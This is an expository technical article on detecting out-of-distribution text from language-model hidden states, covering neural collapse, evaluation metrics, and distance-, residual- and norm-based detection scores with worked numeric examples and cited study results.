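# Neural collapse and the detection of unfamiliar text from language-model hidden states

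## Unfamiliar text, hidden states and neural collapse

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the data a model learned its task from. Many detectors for text classifiers use hidden states, the vectors a neural network computes on the way from a text to an answer. They treat a text as unfamiliar if its vector lies far from the vectors of familiar texts. Training a network to classify texts pulls the vectors of each class together, and neural collapse is the limit of this tendency. Whether this makes unfamiliar text easier or harder to detect depends on how the text differs from familiar texts.

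A banking assistant shows why such a detector is needed. It usually contains an intent classifier, a model that sorts each message into one of a fixed list of requests ("intents"), such as reporting fraud or changing a PIN. Customers do not know the list, so they may ask for things that are not on it. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on ten banking intents and held back five others, including questions about when a bill is due. They then took one of these due-date questions, about a water bill, and blanked out the words that its intent most often shared with the known "bill balance" intent, such as "bill" and "pay". The classifier still labelled what remained as a question about the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84. In a working assistant, a customer would then get the answer to a different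 question. A false alarm does less harm because, as Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) note in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, a fallback reply only prompts the user to try again.

### From a text to one vector

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. Each layer updates every vector by mixing in information from other positions. The vector a layer computes for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer, and it has 768 entries in the smaller models common in this research.

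A detector needs a single vector for the whole text. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa place a marker in front of the text. Each position can use information from every other position, so the marker's vector can represent the whole text. In models that predict the next token, such as the GPT family, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text. Averaging the vectors of all tokens works for either type.

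The choice of vector to represent a text affects how well unfamiliar text is detected. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, ran a distance-based detector on RoBERTa before any task training, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts. The detector also accepted 71% of texts from unseen classes when it used the first-token vector, but 48% when it used an average over the tokens of the first and last layers. For texts from an unfamiliar source, the average did somewhat worse, accepting 36% compared with 30% for the first-token vector.

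The vectors are learned in two stages. Pretraining trains the network to fill in missing words or predict the next one in a large general corpus, without task labels. Fine-tuning then adds a linear layer with one weight vector per class and adjusts the network's weights on labelled examples. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) plotted RoBERTa's vectors after each stage in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. After pretraining, each dataset formed one cluster with its classes mixed together. After fine-tuning, the dataset used for fine-tuning had split into a separate cluster for each class.

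### Three kinds of unfamiliar text

"In-distribution" here means similar to the task's training set. A film review is therefore out of distribution for a classifier of banking requests, even if the pretraining corpus contains many film reviews.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, start from the assumption that a text's representation splits into two independent parts. Semantic features vary with the label; in a review, words such as "best" belong here. Background features, such as the word "movie", have the same distribution whatever the label. Either part can change:

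- **New-class shift** changes the semantic features. A system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.
- **Background shift** changes the source or style while the labels still apply. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives a book review.
- **Cross-task shift** changes both. A sentiment classifier receives a news article.

Real texts rarely show only one of these changes, since a new class tends to bring new vocabulary, so Arora and colleagues sort their test cases by whichever change dominates. They leave out cross-task shift because, they argue, users usually know what a system is for.

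Researchers use these names inconsistently, "semantic shift" most of all. Chen and colleagues use it for unseen classes of the training task. Uppaal and colleagues use it for pairs of different datasets, such as newsgroup posts and film reviews, and have another name for unseen classes.

| Kind of shift | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Uppaal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-class | semantic shift | semantic shift | same-domain shift |
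| Background | background shift | non-semantic shift | background shift |
| Cross-task | task shift (left out) | cross-task setting | semantic shift |

So when one paper reports that fine-tuning helps with semantic shift and another that it hurts, the two may not disagree at all.

### Test sets

Five datasets recur throughout this research:

- **CLINC150** holds 22,500 short requests to a digital assistant, spread over 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of them.
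- **20 Newsgroups** holds about 20,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups, labelled by group.
- **SST-2** holds short film reviews, about 19 tokens long on average, labelled positive or negative.
- **IMDB** holds 50,000 film reviews with the same two labels and an average length of about 230 tokens.
- **NewsCategory** holds HuffPost news items in 41 topics, some of which researchers hold back to serve as new classes.

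CLINC150 dates from 2019 and is still in use. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) evaluates on the CLINC150 test split, which has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses both CLINC150 and Banking77, a set of 13,083 banking messages in 77 intents.

Two of these tests are easier than they look. Larson and colleagues collected CLINC150's out-of-scope requests to match the others in style, but when Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them, only four had anything to do with banking and none with credit cards. Most of these requests are therefore off topic for a banking assistant. In the standard test of background shift, SST-2 against IMDB, text length alone is enough to tell most of the texts apart.

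### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the following example, a higher score means "more unfamiliar". Suppose twenty familiar messages score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five unfamiliar ones score 8.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40.

AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The example has 100 such pairs. The unfamiliar message at 8.5 scores higher than eight familiar messages, the one at 18.5 scores higher than eighteen, and the other three score higher than all twenty. That is 86 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure became standard with Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,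 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In the example, the threshold falls between 19 and 20. Two of the five unfamiliar messages fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar inputs at the threshold used in practice.

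Some papers call the same quantity FAR95. Arora and colleagues instead use FAR95 for the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, this share is 60%, because catching the message at 8.5 means flagging twelve familiar messages too. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) note the disagreement and report both versions in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*.

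### Softmax confidence as an alarm

The obvious detector needs no vectors at all: reject whatever the classifier is unsure about. A classifier's final layer computes a number z for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. Two features of the formula make confidence a questionable sign of unfamiliar text. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability, so with two classes, a logit gap of 3 already gives a confidence of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

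Softmax confidence still separated real digits from that same noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. It ranked the inputs quite well even though it was useless as a probability. This explains why softmax confidence has survived as the baseline that every new detector has to beat.

On CLINC150, how well a classifier's confidence appears to detect out-of-scope requests depends on the measure used. Larson and colleagues put a threshold on BERT's confidence and obtained 96.2% accuracy on in-scope requests, but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Podolskiy and colleagues, using RoBERTa, report an AUROC of 0.971 and an FPR95 of 12.5% for softmax confidence, against 0.984 and 7.3% for the Mahalanobis score, a distance to the nearest class mean. The models differ, but much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the threshold,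 which Larson and colleagues tuned for the best overall score on a validation set where 3,000 of the 3,100 examples were in-scope.

Confidence is less reliable for detecting a new class that resembles a known one. Zhang and colleagues held back 27 of the 77 intents in Banking77 and trained RoBERTa on five examples of each remaining intent. Only 46.3% of the messages that the model flagged as unfamiliar belonged to a held-back intent.

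Background shift is harder to detect for a more basic reason, which Arora and colleagues derive by splitting features into semantic and background ones. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) p(y). If semantic and background features are independent, p(x | y) is the product of a semantic factor and a background factor. The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about the background, even an unfamiliar one.

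Their experiments largely support this. They compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2 fine-tuned on the familiar texts. With SST-2 as the familiar data, confidence reached an AUROC of 0.662 on IMDB and 0.575 on Yelp business reviews, while perplexity reached 0.979 and 0.987. Confidence did better on held-back NewsCategory topics, with 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity. Chen and colleagues also found softmax confidence weak under background shift, with an average FPR95 of 89% across four tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that some detectors performed worse than chance on SST-2 against Yelp.

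One could object that the classifier's confidence is justified here. Arora and colleagues' SST-2 model was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on its own test data (93.8%), and they suggest that adapting the model to the new source may be wiser than rejecting its texts. That works only while accuracy holds up. In the same study, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% on a dataset from a different source. Chen and colleagues argue that a cautious system should reject such inputs where errors have serious consequences. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so it is reasonable to want a warning even if one then overrides it.

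### Neural collapse

The hidden state may still hold the background information that the label probabilities lack. How much survives fine-tuning is an open matter, and neural collapse describes the extreme case for the familiar classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered the pattern in image classifiers. They trained three network architectures on seven image datasets and kept going long after the error on the training images had effectively reached zero, for 300 to 350 passes through the data. Four regularities emerged in the last layer:

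- **NC1, variability collapse:** the vectors of each class gather at their class mean.
- **NC2, equal spread:** after subtraction of the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as wide as geometry allows.
- **NC3, alignment:** each class's weight vector in the final linear layer points in the same direction as its centred class mean.
- **NC4, nearest mean:** the classifier's decision reduces to picking the class whose mean lies closest.

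Measuring NC1 takes two covariance matrices. The within-class covariance Σ_W records how vectors scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B records how the class means scatter around the overall mean. With C classes,

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. In one dimension this is easy to follow. Put two class means at +1 and −1, so that Σ_B = 1. If the variance within each class is 0.25, NC1 is 0.125; if it shrinks to 0.01, NC1 falls to 0.005. Moving the means further apart lowers NC1 as well, while stretching all vectors by the same factor changes nothing.

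Because of the pseudo-inverse, NC1 counts within-class scatter only along the directions in which the class means differ, and C classes have at most C − 1 of these. For a sentiment classifier with two classes and 768-entry vectors, NC1 measures scatter along a single direction. It can approach zero while the vectors still vary in the other 767, and a detector might be able to use that variation.

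Under NC2, the target cosine between any two centred class means is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This follows because centred class means add up to zero. If they all have length one and every pair has the same cosine a, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a, and setting this to zero gives the target value. The means of two classes then point in opposite directions, those of three lie 120 degrees apart, and those of the 150 intents in CLINC150 would be almost at right angles, with a cosine of about −0.007.

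*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) suggests why training tends toward collapse. It studies a simplified model that treats the last-layer vectors as free variables under the usual classification loss, with a penalty on large values. In this model, every global minimum is a collapsed arrangement, and there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck. A real network cannot set its vectors freely, so the result does not guarantee that its training will reach collapse.

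Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the conditions under which collapse is normally expected: no more classes than the vector's dimension plus one, equally large classes, clean labels, and training past zero error. CLINC150 satisfies the first two, with 100 training examples for each of its 150 intents. Text classifiers may not be trained long enough to meet the last condition. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their RoBERTa classifiers for three passes through the data, Chen and colleagues for five, and Uppaal and colleagues for ten. A pretrained model starts from far better vectors than an untrained image network and may need fewer passes, but this would have to be measured.

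Neural collapse also differs from representational collapse, in which fine-tuning removes general information that the hidden states gained in pretraining. The two can occur together, and papers on detection sometimes conflate them. In the strict sense, neural collapse concerns only the familiar classes, and none of its four properties determines where the vector of an unfamiliar text will lie.

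## How distance, residual and norm scores are computed

A detection score turns a text's vector into a single number, and most scores follow the same procedure. The detector's builder runs familiar texts through the model and estimates a few quantities from their vectors, such as the mean of each class. The detector then uses these quantities to compute a score from a new text's vector, and compares that score with a threshold.

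Setting the threshold requires only familiar texts. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual method for nearest-neighbour distances, which also works for any other score on which a high value means "unfamiliar". For a chosen false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the score at position n(1 − a) when the scores of n familiar inputs are sorted in ascending order. With 1,000 familiar texts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. Familiar texts that the model has not trained on are safer to use, because a fine-tuned model may pack its own training texts more tightly around the class means than new texts from the same source. A threshold based on the training texts would then reject too many of the new ones.

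An example with three-entry vectors shows how the scores differ. Three classes have their means at (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0). The means are equally long and 120 degrees apart, as NC2 requires for three classes. Familiar vectors scatter around them in a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. Three unfamiliar texts arrive:

- **Input A** = (0.2, 0, 0) lies in the same plane as the means, but in the gap between the classes.
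- **Input B** = (1, 0, 0.5) lies above the first class mean, outside the plane.
- **Input C** = (1, 0, 0) lies exactly on the first class mean.

No score can identify C as unfamiliar, because every score is a function of the vector, and C has the vector of a perfectly typical member of the first class. Collapse might produce vectors like this if it also pulls those of novel texts onto the known class means.

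### Distance to the nearest class mean

The simplest score needs only the class means. Average the training vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c, then measure how far the new vector v lies from the closest one:

Euclidean score(v) = min_c ‖v − μ_c‖

A lies 0.8 from the nearest class mean and B lies 0.5 from it. About 95% of familiar vectors lie within 0.28 of their class mean, so a threshold at 0.28 flags both A and B as unfamiliar.

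A deviation of 0.5 means little in a direction where familiar vectors vary a lot, and a great deal where they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis score therefore scales each direction by its usual spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the hidden vectors of image classifiers. It requires a covariance matrix, estimated from the N training vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its class:

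Σ_W = (1/N) Σ_i (v_i − μ_c(i)) (v_i − μ_c(i))ᵀ

Mahalanobis score(v) = min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

Here c(i) is the class of training text i. All classes share one matrix, the within-class covariance from the definition of NC1. Computing the score requires inverting this matrix, which collapse drives towards zero.

In the example, the variance is 0.01 in every direction, so the score is the squared distance times 100. A scores 0.64 × 100 = 64, and B scores 0.25 × 100 = 25. Both are far above the 95% threshold of 7.8. If familiar vectors had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the third direction, B's score would drop to 1, below the threshold, although its Euclidean distance would still be 0.5.

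Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by a link to the softmax classifier. If the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and all classes are equally frequent, then by Bayes' rule the probability of class c given v is proportional to exp(−M_c(v)/2), where M_c(v) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from v to the mean of class c. Expanding M_c(v) gives a term vᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ v that is the same for all classes and cancels. The remaining terms are linear in v, as in a softmax classifier.

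The cancellation also explains why softmax confidence can fail, because the probabilities depend only on differences between the squared distances. A's squared distances to the three means are 64, 125 and 125, so a classifier of this kind assigns A to the first class with a probability within a trillionth of 1. The Mahalanobis score keeps the smallest squared distance, 64, which shows that A is far from all three means.

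Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The score reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for softmax confidence. For text, Podolskiy and colleagues found that the score did better than softmax confidence with fine-tuned RoBERTa on every dataset they tried. On SNIPS, a set of seven assistant intents, some of which they held out of training, the AUROC was 0.976 against 0.953, although both figures varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between runs. But the result depends on the encoder. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.871, against 0.937 for softmax confidence.

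### One mean for all texts, and the relative Mahalanobis score

Without class labels, one can still compute a Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean μ_0, using the overall covariance Σ_0:

M_0(v) = (v − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (v − μ_0)

This version needs only a set of familiar texts and a pretrained model. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) built a text detector on it in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. Podolskiy and colleagues describe this version as the marginal Mahalanobis distance.

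The overall covariance includes the distances between the classes. In the example, the overall mean is the origin and the variances along the three axes are about 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. B still has a high score of 27, but A scores 0.08, which is lower than the class means' score of 2. An input in the gap between the classes is close to the average of all familiar texts, so it gets an especially low score, as if it were ordinary text.

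The class-based score has a different weakness that doesn't show up in three dimensions. Suppose the vectors have 768 entries, and A and B vary in the other 765 directions just as familiar vectors do. Each of these directions adds about 1 to every vector's score, on average. The 95% threshold rises to about 834, while A now scores 829 on average and B 790. The detector would miss A about half the time and B seven times out of eight, because random variation in the other directions obscures the one direction that matters.

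Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in an image classifier. They wrote the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix:

M(v) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is the deviation along eigenvector d and λ_d is the variance of familiar data in that direction. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the rest they looked alike, yet those directions made up much of the total. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the label-free distance:

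Relative score(v) = min_c M_c(v) − M_0(v)

In a direction that does not separate the classes, the spread within a class is about the same as the overall spread, so the two terms cancel. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811 in this experiment, and from 0.831 to 1 in a simulation where familiar and unfamiliar data differed in only one direction.

The third direction adds 25 to both of B's distances, so the subtraction cancels it and B scores −2, the same as C. A still scores 64. The relative score therefore suits unfamiliar texts that deviate in the directions that separate the known classes. If a change of source or style shows up mainly in other directions, the subtraction removes the evidence of it.

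Ren and colleagues also tested the relative score on text, using BERT and the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. On pretrained features, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. On fine-tuned features, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.976 for the relative score and 0.979 for the ordinary one. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the distracting directions. Fine-tuning did not do this for a BERT model tested on DNA sequences from unseen bacteria. The ordinary score's AUROC fell from 0.775 early in fine-tuning to 0.559 at the end, when the relative score's was 0.720.

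### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The Mahalanobis score describes each class by a mean and a shared spread, which works only if the classes have roughly the shape of a normal distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the vectors of an image classifier, and none of the classes passed it. Their score does without such assumptions:

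1. Divide every familiar vector by its length and store the results.
2. Divide the new vector by its length as well.
3. Measure its Euclidean distance to all the stored vectors and take the k-th smallest distance as the score.

The method uses no class means, labels or covariance matrix. The score roughly measures density, because few familiar vectors lie nearby when the k-th neighbour is far away. The best k depends on how much data is stored. Using validation, Sun and colleagues chose a k of 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best k was 10 and FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

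Dividing each vector by its length improved FPR95 on ImageNet by 61%. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and distances between long vectors can be large even when they point in similar directions. Without the division, familiar images could therefore look more isolated than unfamiliar ones.

But a vector's length can also help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. Dividing by length turns A into (1, 0, 0), which makes it indistinguishable from C. With 1,000 familiar vectors per class and k = 10, A and C both score about 0.01, well below the 95% threshold of about 0.06. B still scores about 0.2 because its direction differs from every class mean's.

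Adding the length back as a separate term can fix this. Liu and Qin (2023) did so on ImageNet in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* and raised the nearest-neighbour score's average AUROC from 0.824 to 0.864.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis score. On text, neither is consistently better. Uppaal and colleagues compared them using fine-tuned RoBERTa. On unseen NewsCategory topics, the AUROC was 0.925 for nearest neighbours and 0.877 for the Mahalanobis score. When the model was fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups and tested on RTE, a set of sentence pairs for judging inference, nearest neighbours had the lower AUROC, 0.922 against 0.945.

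### The subspace residual and ViM

Familiar vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The subspace residual measures how much of a new vector lies outside the main directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, compute it as follows:

1. Move the origin to a point o where the biases in the final layer disappear, so that each logit is simply the product of a weight vector and v − o.
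2. Collect the shifted familiar vectors as the rows of a matrix X and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX.
3. Keep the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the main directions, and put the remaining ones in a matrix R.
4. For a new vector, compute ‖Rᵀ(v − o)‖.

All biases in the example are zero, so the origin stays where it is. The two main directions span the plane of the class means. A and C have a residual of 0, and B has a residual of 0.5.

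The residual is useful partly because it captures information that the logits lack. If a vector changes at right angles to all the weight vectors, no logit changes. A classifier with 150 intents and 768-entry vectors has at least 618 independent directions of this kind, so a text can have normal logits and still have a large residual.

The residual does not measure which class a text resembles, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also notes. This matters when the unfamiliar inputs are similar to the known classes. For a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report that the residual alone detected texture images with an AUROC of 0.977, but photographs of unseen plant species with only 0.768. The average residual was also much smaller for the plant photographs (4.65) than for the texture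 images (8.16).

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits. It treats "unfamiliar" as one more class, and the residual supplies the logit of that class:

l_0 = α ‖Rᵀ(v − o)‖

ViM(v) = exp(l_0) / (exp(l_0) + Σ_k exp(l_k))

The constant α is the average largest logit of training inputs divided by their average residual. It puts the new logit on the same scale as the old ones. Without it, either the new logit or the old ones would dominate the softmax.

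If each weight vector in the example equals its class mean, the average largest logit is about 1 and the average residual is about 0.08, so α is about 12.5. B has a virtual logit of 6.3 and a largest ordinary logit of 1, which gives it a ViM score of 0.99. A has a virtual logit of 0 and ordinary logits of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which give it a score of 0.25. That is lower than the 0.41 of a familiar input with average logits and an average residual. A's small logits raise its score slightly above C's 0.20, but it is still well below the threshold.

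Wang and colleagues set the number of main directions, D, to 512 for vectors with up to 1,500 entries, and found that results changed little over a wide range of values. *In or Out?* (2023) also uses 512 for 768-entry vectors, which leaves 256 directions for the residual, and uses half the number of entries for smaller vectors. Both rules come from image classifiers with many classes. In a nearly collapsed sentiment classifier, the two classes differ along a single direction, so the other 511 main directions would consist of variation within the classes. Any evidence of unfamiliarity in those directions would not count towards the residual.

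On the ImageNet network described above, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.866 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.841 for the residual alone. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, ViM was only slightly ahead of the Mahalanobis score, at 0.962 to 0.960. Wang and colleagues tested ViM only on images.

### Vector length, NECO and NCI

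A plain norm score is the length of the vector, ‖v‖, and short vectors count as unfamiliar. The score flags A, whose length is 0.2, because familiar vectors have lengths around 1. B has length 1.12, so it scores as more familiar than the average familiar input.

NECO compares two lengths. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, project the vector onto the main directions of the familiar data and divide the length of the projection by the full length:

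NECO(v) = ‖Pv‖ / ‖v‖

P projects onto the first d principal components of the training vectors. A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar input. The method assumes that, as training continues, the average vector of unfamiliar data becomes perpendicular to the class means of the familiar data, a property Ben Ammar and colleagues call NC5. They observed this tendency in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They also prove that if NC1, NC2 and NC5 hold, the ratio is zero for the average unfamiliar vector, but they note that it need not be zero for every unfamiliar vector.

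An input at (0, 0, 0.5) would fit the assumption exactly and have a ratio of 0. B has a ratio of 1/1.12 = 0.89, which is still low enough to flag, since 95% of familiar vectors have a ratio above 0.98. A lies in the plane of the means, so its ratio is 1.

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit. In the example, the product detects A, which the ratio missed, but misses B, which the ratio detected. A's largest logit is only 0.2, so its product is far below the familiar range. B's product is 0.89, above the new threshold of 0.83, because familiar logits vary more than familiar ratios. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the product had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, against 33.1% for the largest logit alone.

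NCI, Liu and Qin's method, relies on a different consequence of collapse. If NC1 and NC3 hold, each familiar vector, after subtraction of the overall training mean μ_0, points in the same direction as the weight vector of its class. NCI measures this alignment for the predicted class c and adds a term for length:

NCI(v) = cos(w_c, v − μ_0) · ‖w_c‖ + α ‖v‖₁

The last term uses the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input. For simplicity, the example uses the ordinary length instead, with α = 0.1 and weight vectors equal to the class means. A is perfectly aligned but short, and scores 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. B is long enough but poorly aligned, and scores about 1.01 (roughly 0.89 + 0.11). Both fall below the threshold of about 1.07, while C scores 1.10.

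The benefit of the length term depends on the model. On ImageNet with a convolutional network, it raised Liu and Qin's average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886. On CIFAR-10, where the classes already formed tight clusters, it made no difference. Liu and Qin used images of random pixels to help choose α, so a text version needs different validation data. They tested their method on images, as did Ben Ammar and colleagues, but NCI has since been adapted to next-token prediction.

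The following table collects the results for the example. Each threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

| Score | A | B | C | Flags inputs | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | above 0.28 | A and B |
| Mahalanobis | 64 | 25 | 0 | above 7.8 | A and B |
| Mahalanobis, one mean | 0.08 | 27 | 2.0 | above 5.9 | B |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 64 | −2.0 | −2.0 | above 4.0 | A |
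| Nearest neighbour | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | above 0.06 | B |
| Subspace residual | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | above 0.20 | B |
| ViM | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.20 | above 0.75 | B |
| Norm | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.00 | below 0.85 | A |
| NECO | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | below 0.98 | B |
| NECO × largest logit | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 | below 0.83 | A |
| NCI | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.10 | below 1.07 | A and B |

The three scores that catch both inputs do so partly because there are so few dimensions, as the calculation with 768 entries showed for the Mahalanobis score. The table is more useful for predicting how fine-tuning will affect a score. If fine-tuning flattens the vectors into the plane of the class means, inputs like B disappear, and the residual and the NECO ratio lose their signal. If it also moves unfamiliar texts from the gaps between the means onto the means, inputs like A disappear too.

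### Choice of token and layer

ViM, NCI and the version of NECO that uses the largest logit combine a vector with the classifier's weights or logits, so they normally use the vector that the class weights multiply. In a widely used implementation of RoBERTa, that vector is the first token's hidden state after it has passed through one more fully connected layer and a tanh function. The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and residual scores can use any token and any layer.

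Uppaal and colleagues used the first token's vector from the penultimate layer. Chen and colleagues compared first-token and averaged vectors, and their results suggest that the best choice depends on the expected kind of shift.

A detector can also compute a separate score at each layer and combine the scores afterwards. Each layer then has its own means and covariance, which keeps evidence that averaging the vectors might blur. Lee and colleagues add up the Mahalanobis scores of all layers, with weights from a logistic regression on validation data. In their test with house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984. Adding a small adjustment of the input pixels, which has no direct counterpart for text, raised it to 0.991. But the logistic regression needs both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and people building a detector usually lack unfamiliar ones.

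Xu and colleagues avoid this problem. They compute the label-free Mahalanobis distance at every layer of a pretrained transformer, which gives each text a short list of distances. They then take the lists from the familiar texts and fit a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group of examples.

Adding layers to the Mahalanobis score does not always improve detection. When Wang and colleagues included lower layers of their convolutional network, the average AUROC fell from 0.866 with the final layer alone to 0.56. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that the lower layers of their networks often detected unfamiliar images better than the last one. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so a layer's performance in one model is weak evidence of how well it will work in another.

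### Estimating and inverting the covariance

A covariance matrix for 768-entry vectors has 295,296 distinct entries. The 15,000 training requests in CLINC150 are enough to estimate and invert one, but a new assistant may have only five or ten examples per intent. The matrix has an inverse only if it has full rank. With n examples, its rank is at most n − 1, and the limit is lower if one subtracts a separate mean for each class.

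In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested whether poor detection with little data comes from the covariance estimate or the model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of the 12 intents in ROSTD, a set of assistant requests with added out-of-scope messages. With the covariance estimated from the same 60 examples, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.850. When they kept the same model but estimated the covariance from all 30,000 training requests, the AUROC rose to 0.989, close to the 0.998 of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Most of the gain came with the first 400 requests. Five examples per class were therefore enough for the model to produce useful vectors, but too few to estimate the covariance of those vectors well.

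When a matrix has no inverse, the usual workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions that show variation and gives every other direction a weight of zero. This is a bad default for detection, because an unfamiliar text can then deviate by any amount in a direction where the familiar examples don't vary, and its score will not change. For example, if the familiar examples showed no variation in the third direction, B's score would fall from 25 to 0, because B deviates from its class mean only in that direction.

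Talur and colleagues compared three replacements for the estimated matrix Σ:

- **Diagonal:** keep the variance of each entry and set all the covariances between entries to zero.
- **Shrinkage:** use (1 − α)Σ + α (tr(Σ)/d) I, where I is the identity matrix and tr(Σ)/d is the average variance over the d entries. They fixed α at 0.1.
- **Ledoit–Wolf:** use the same formula, but calculate from the data the α that minimises the expected error.

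With five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC on ROSTD from 0.851 to 0.944. With ROSTD's intents merged into three classes, and therefore only 15 examples in total, the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.949. The other two methods did almost as well. On CLINC150, where five examples for each of 150 intents make 750, the gain was half a point, and it disappeared at ten examples per intent. Shrinkage made the Mahalanobis score usable with little data, but not clearly better than simpler scores. Softmax confidence reached 0.921 on ROSTD with five examples per class, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

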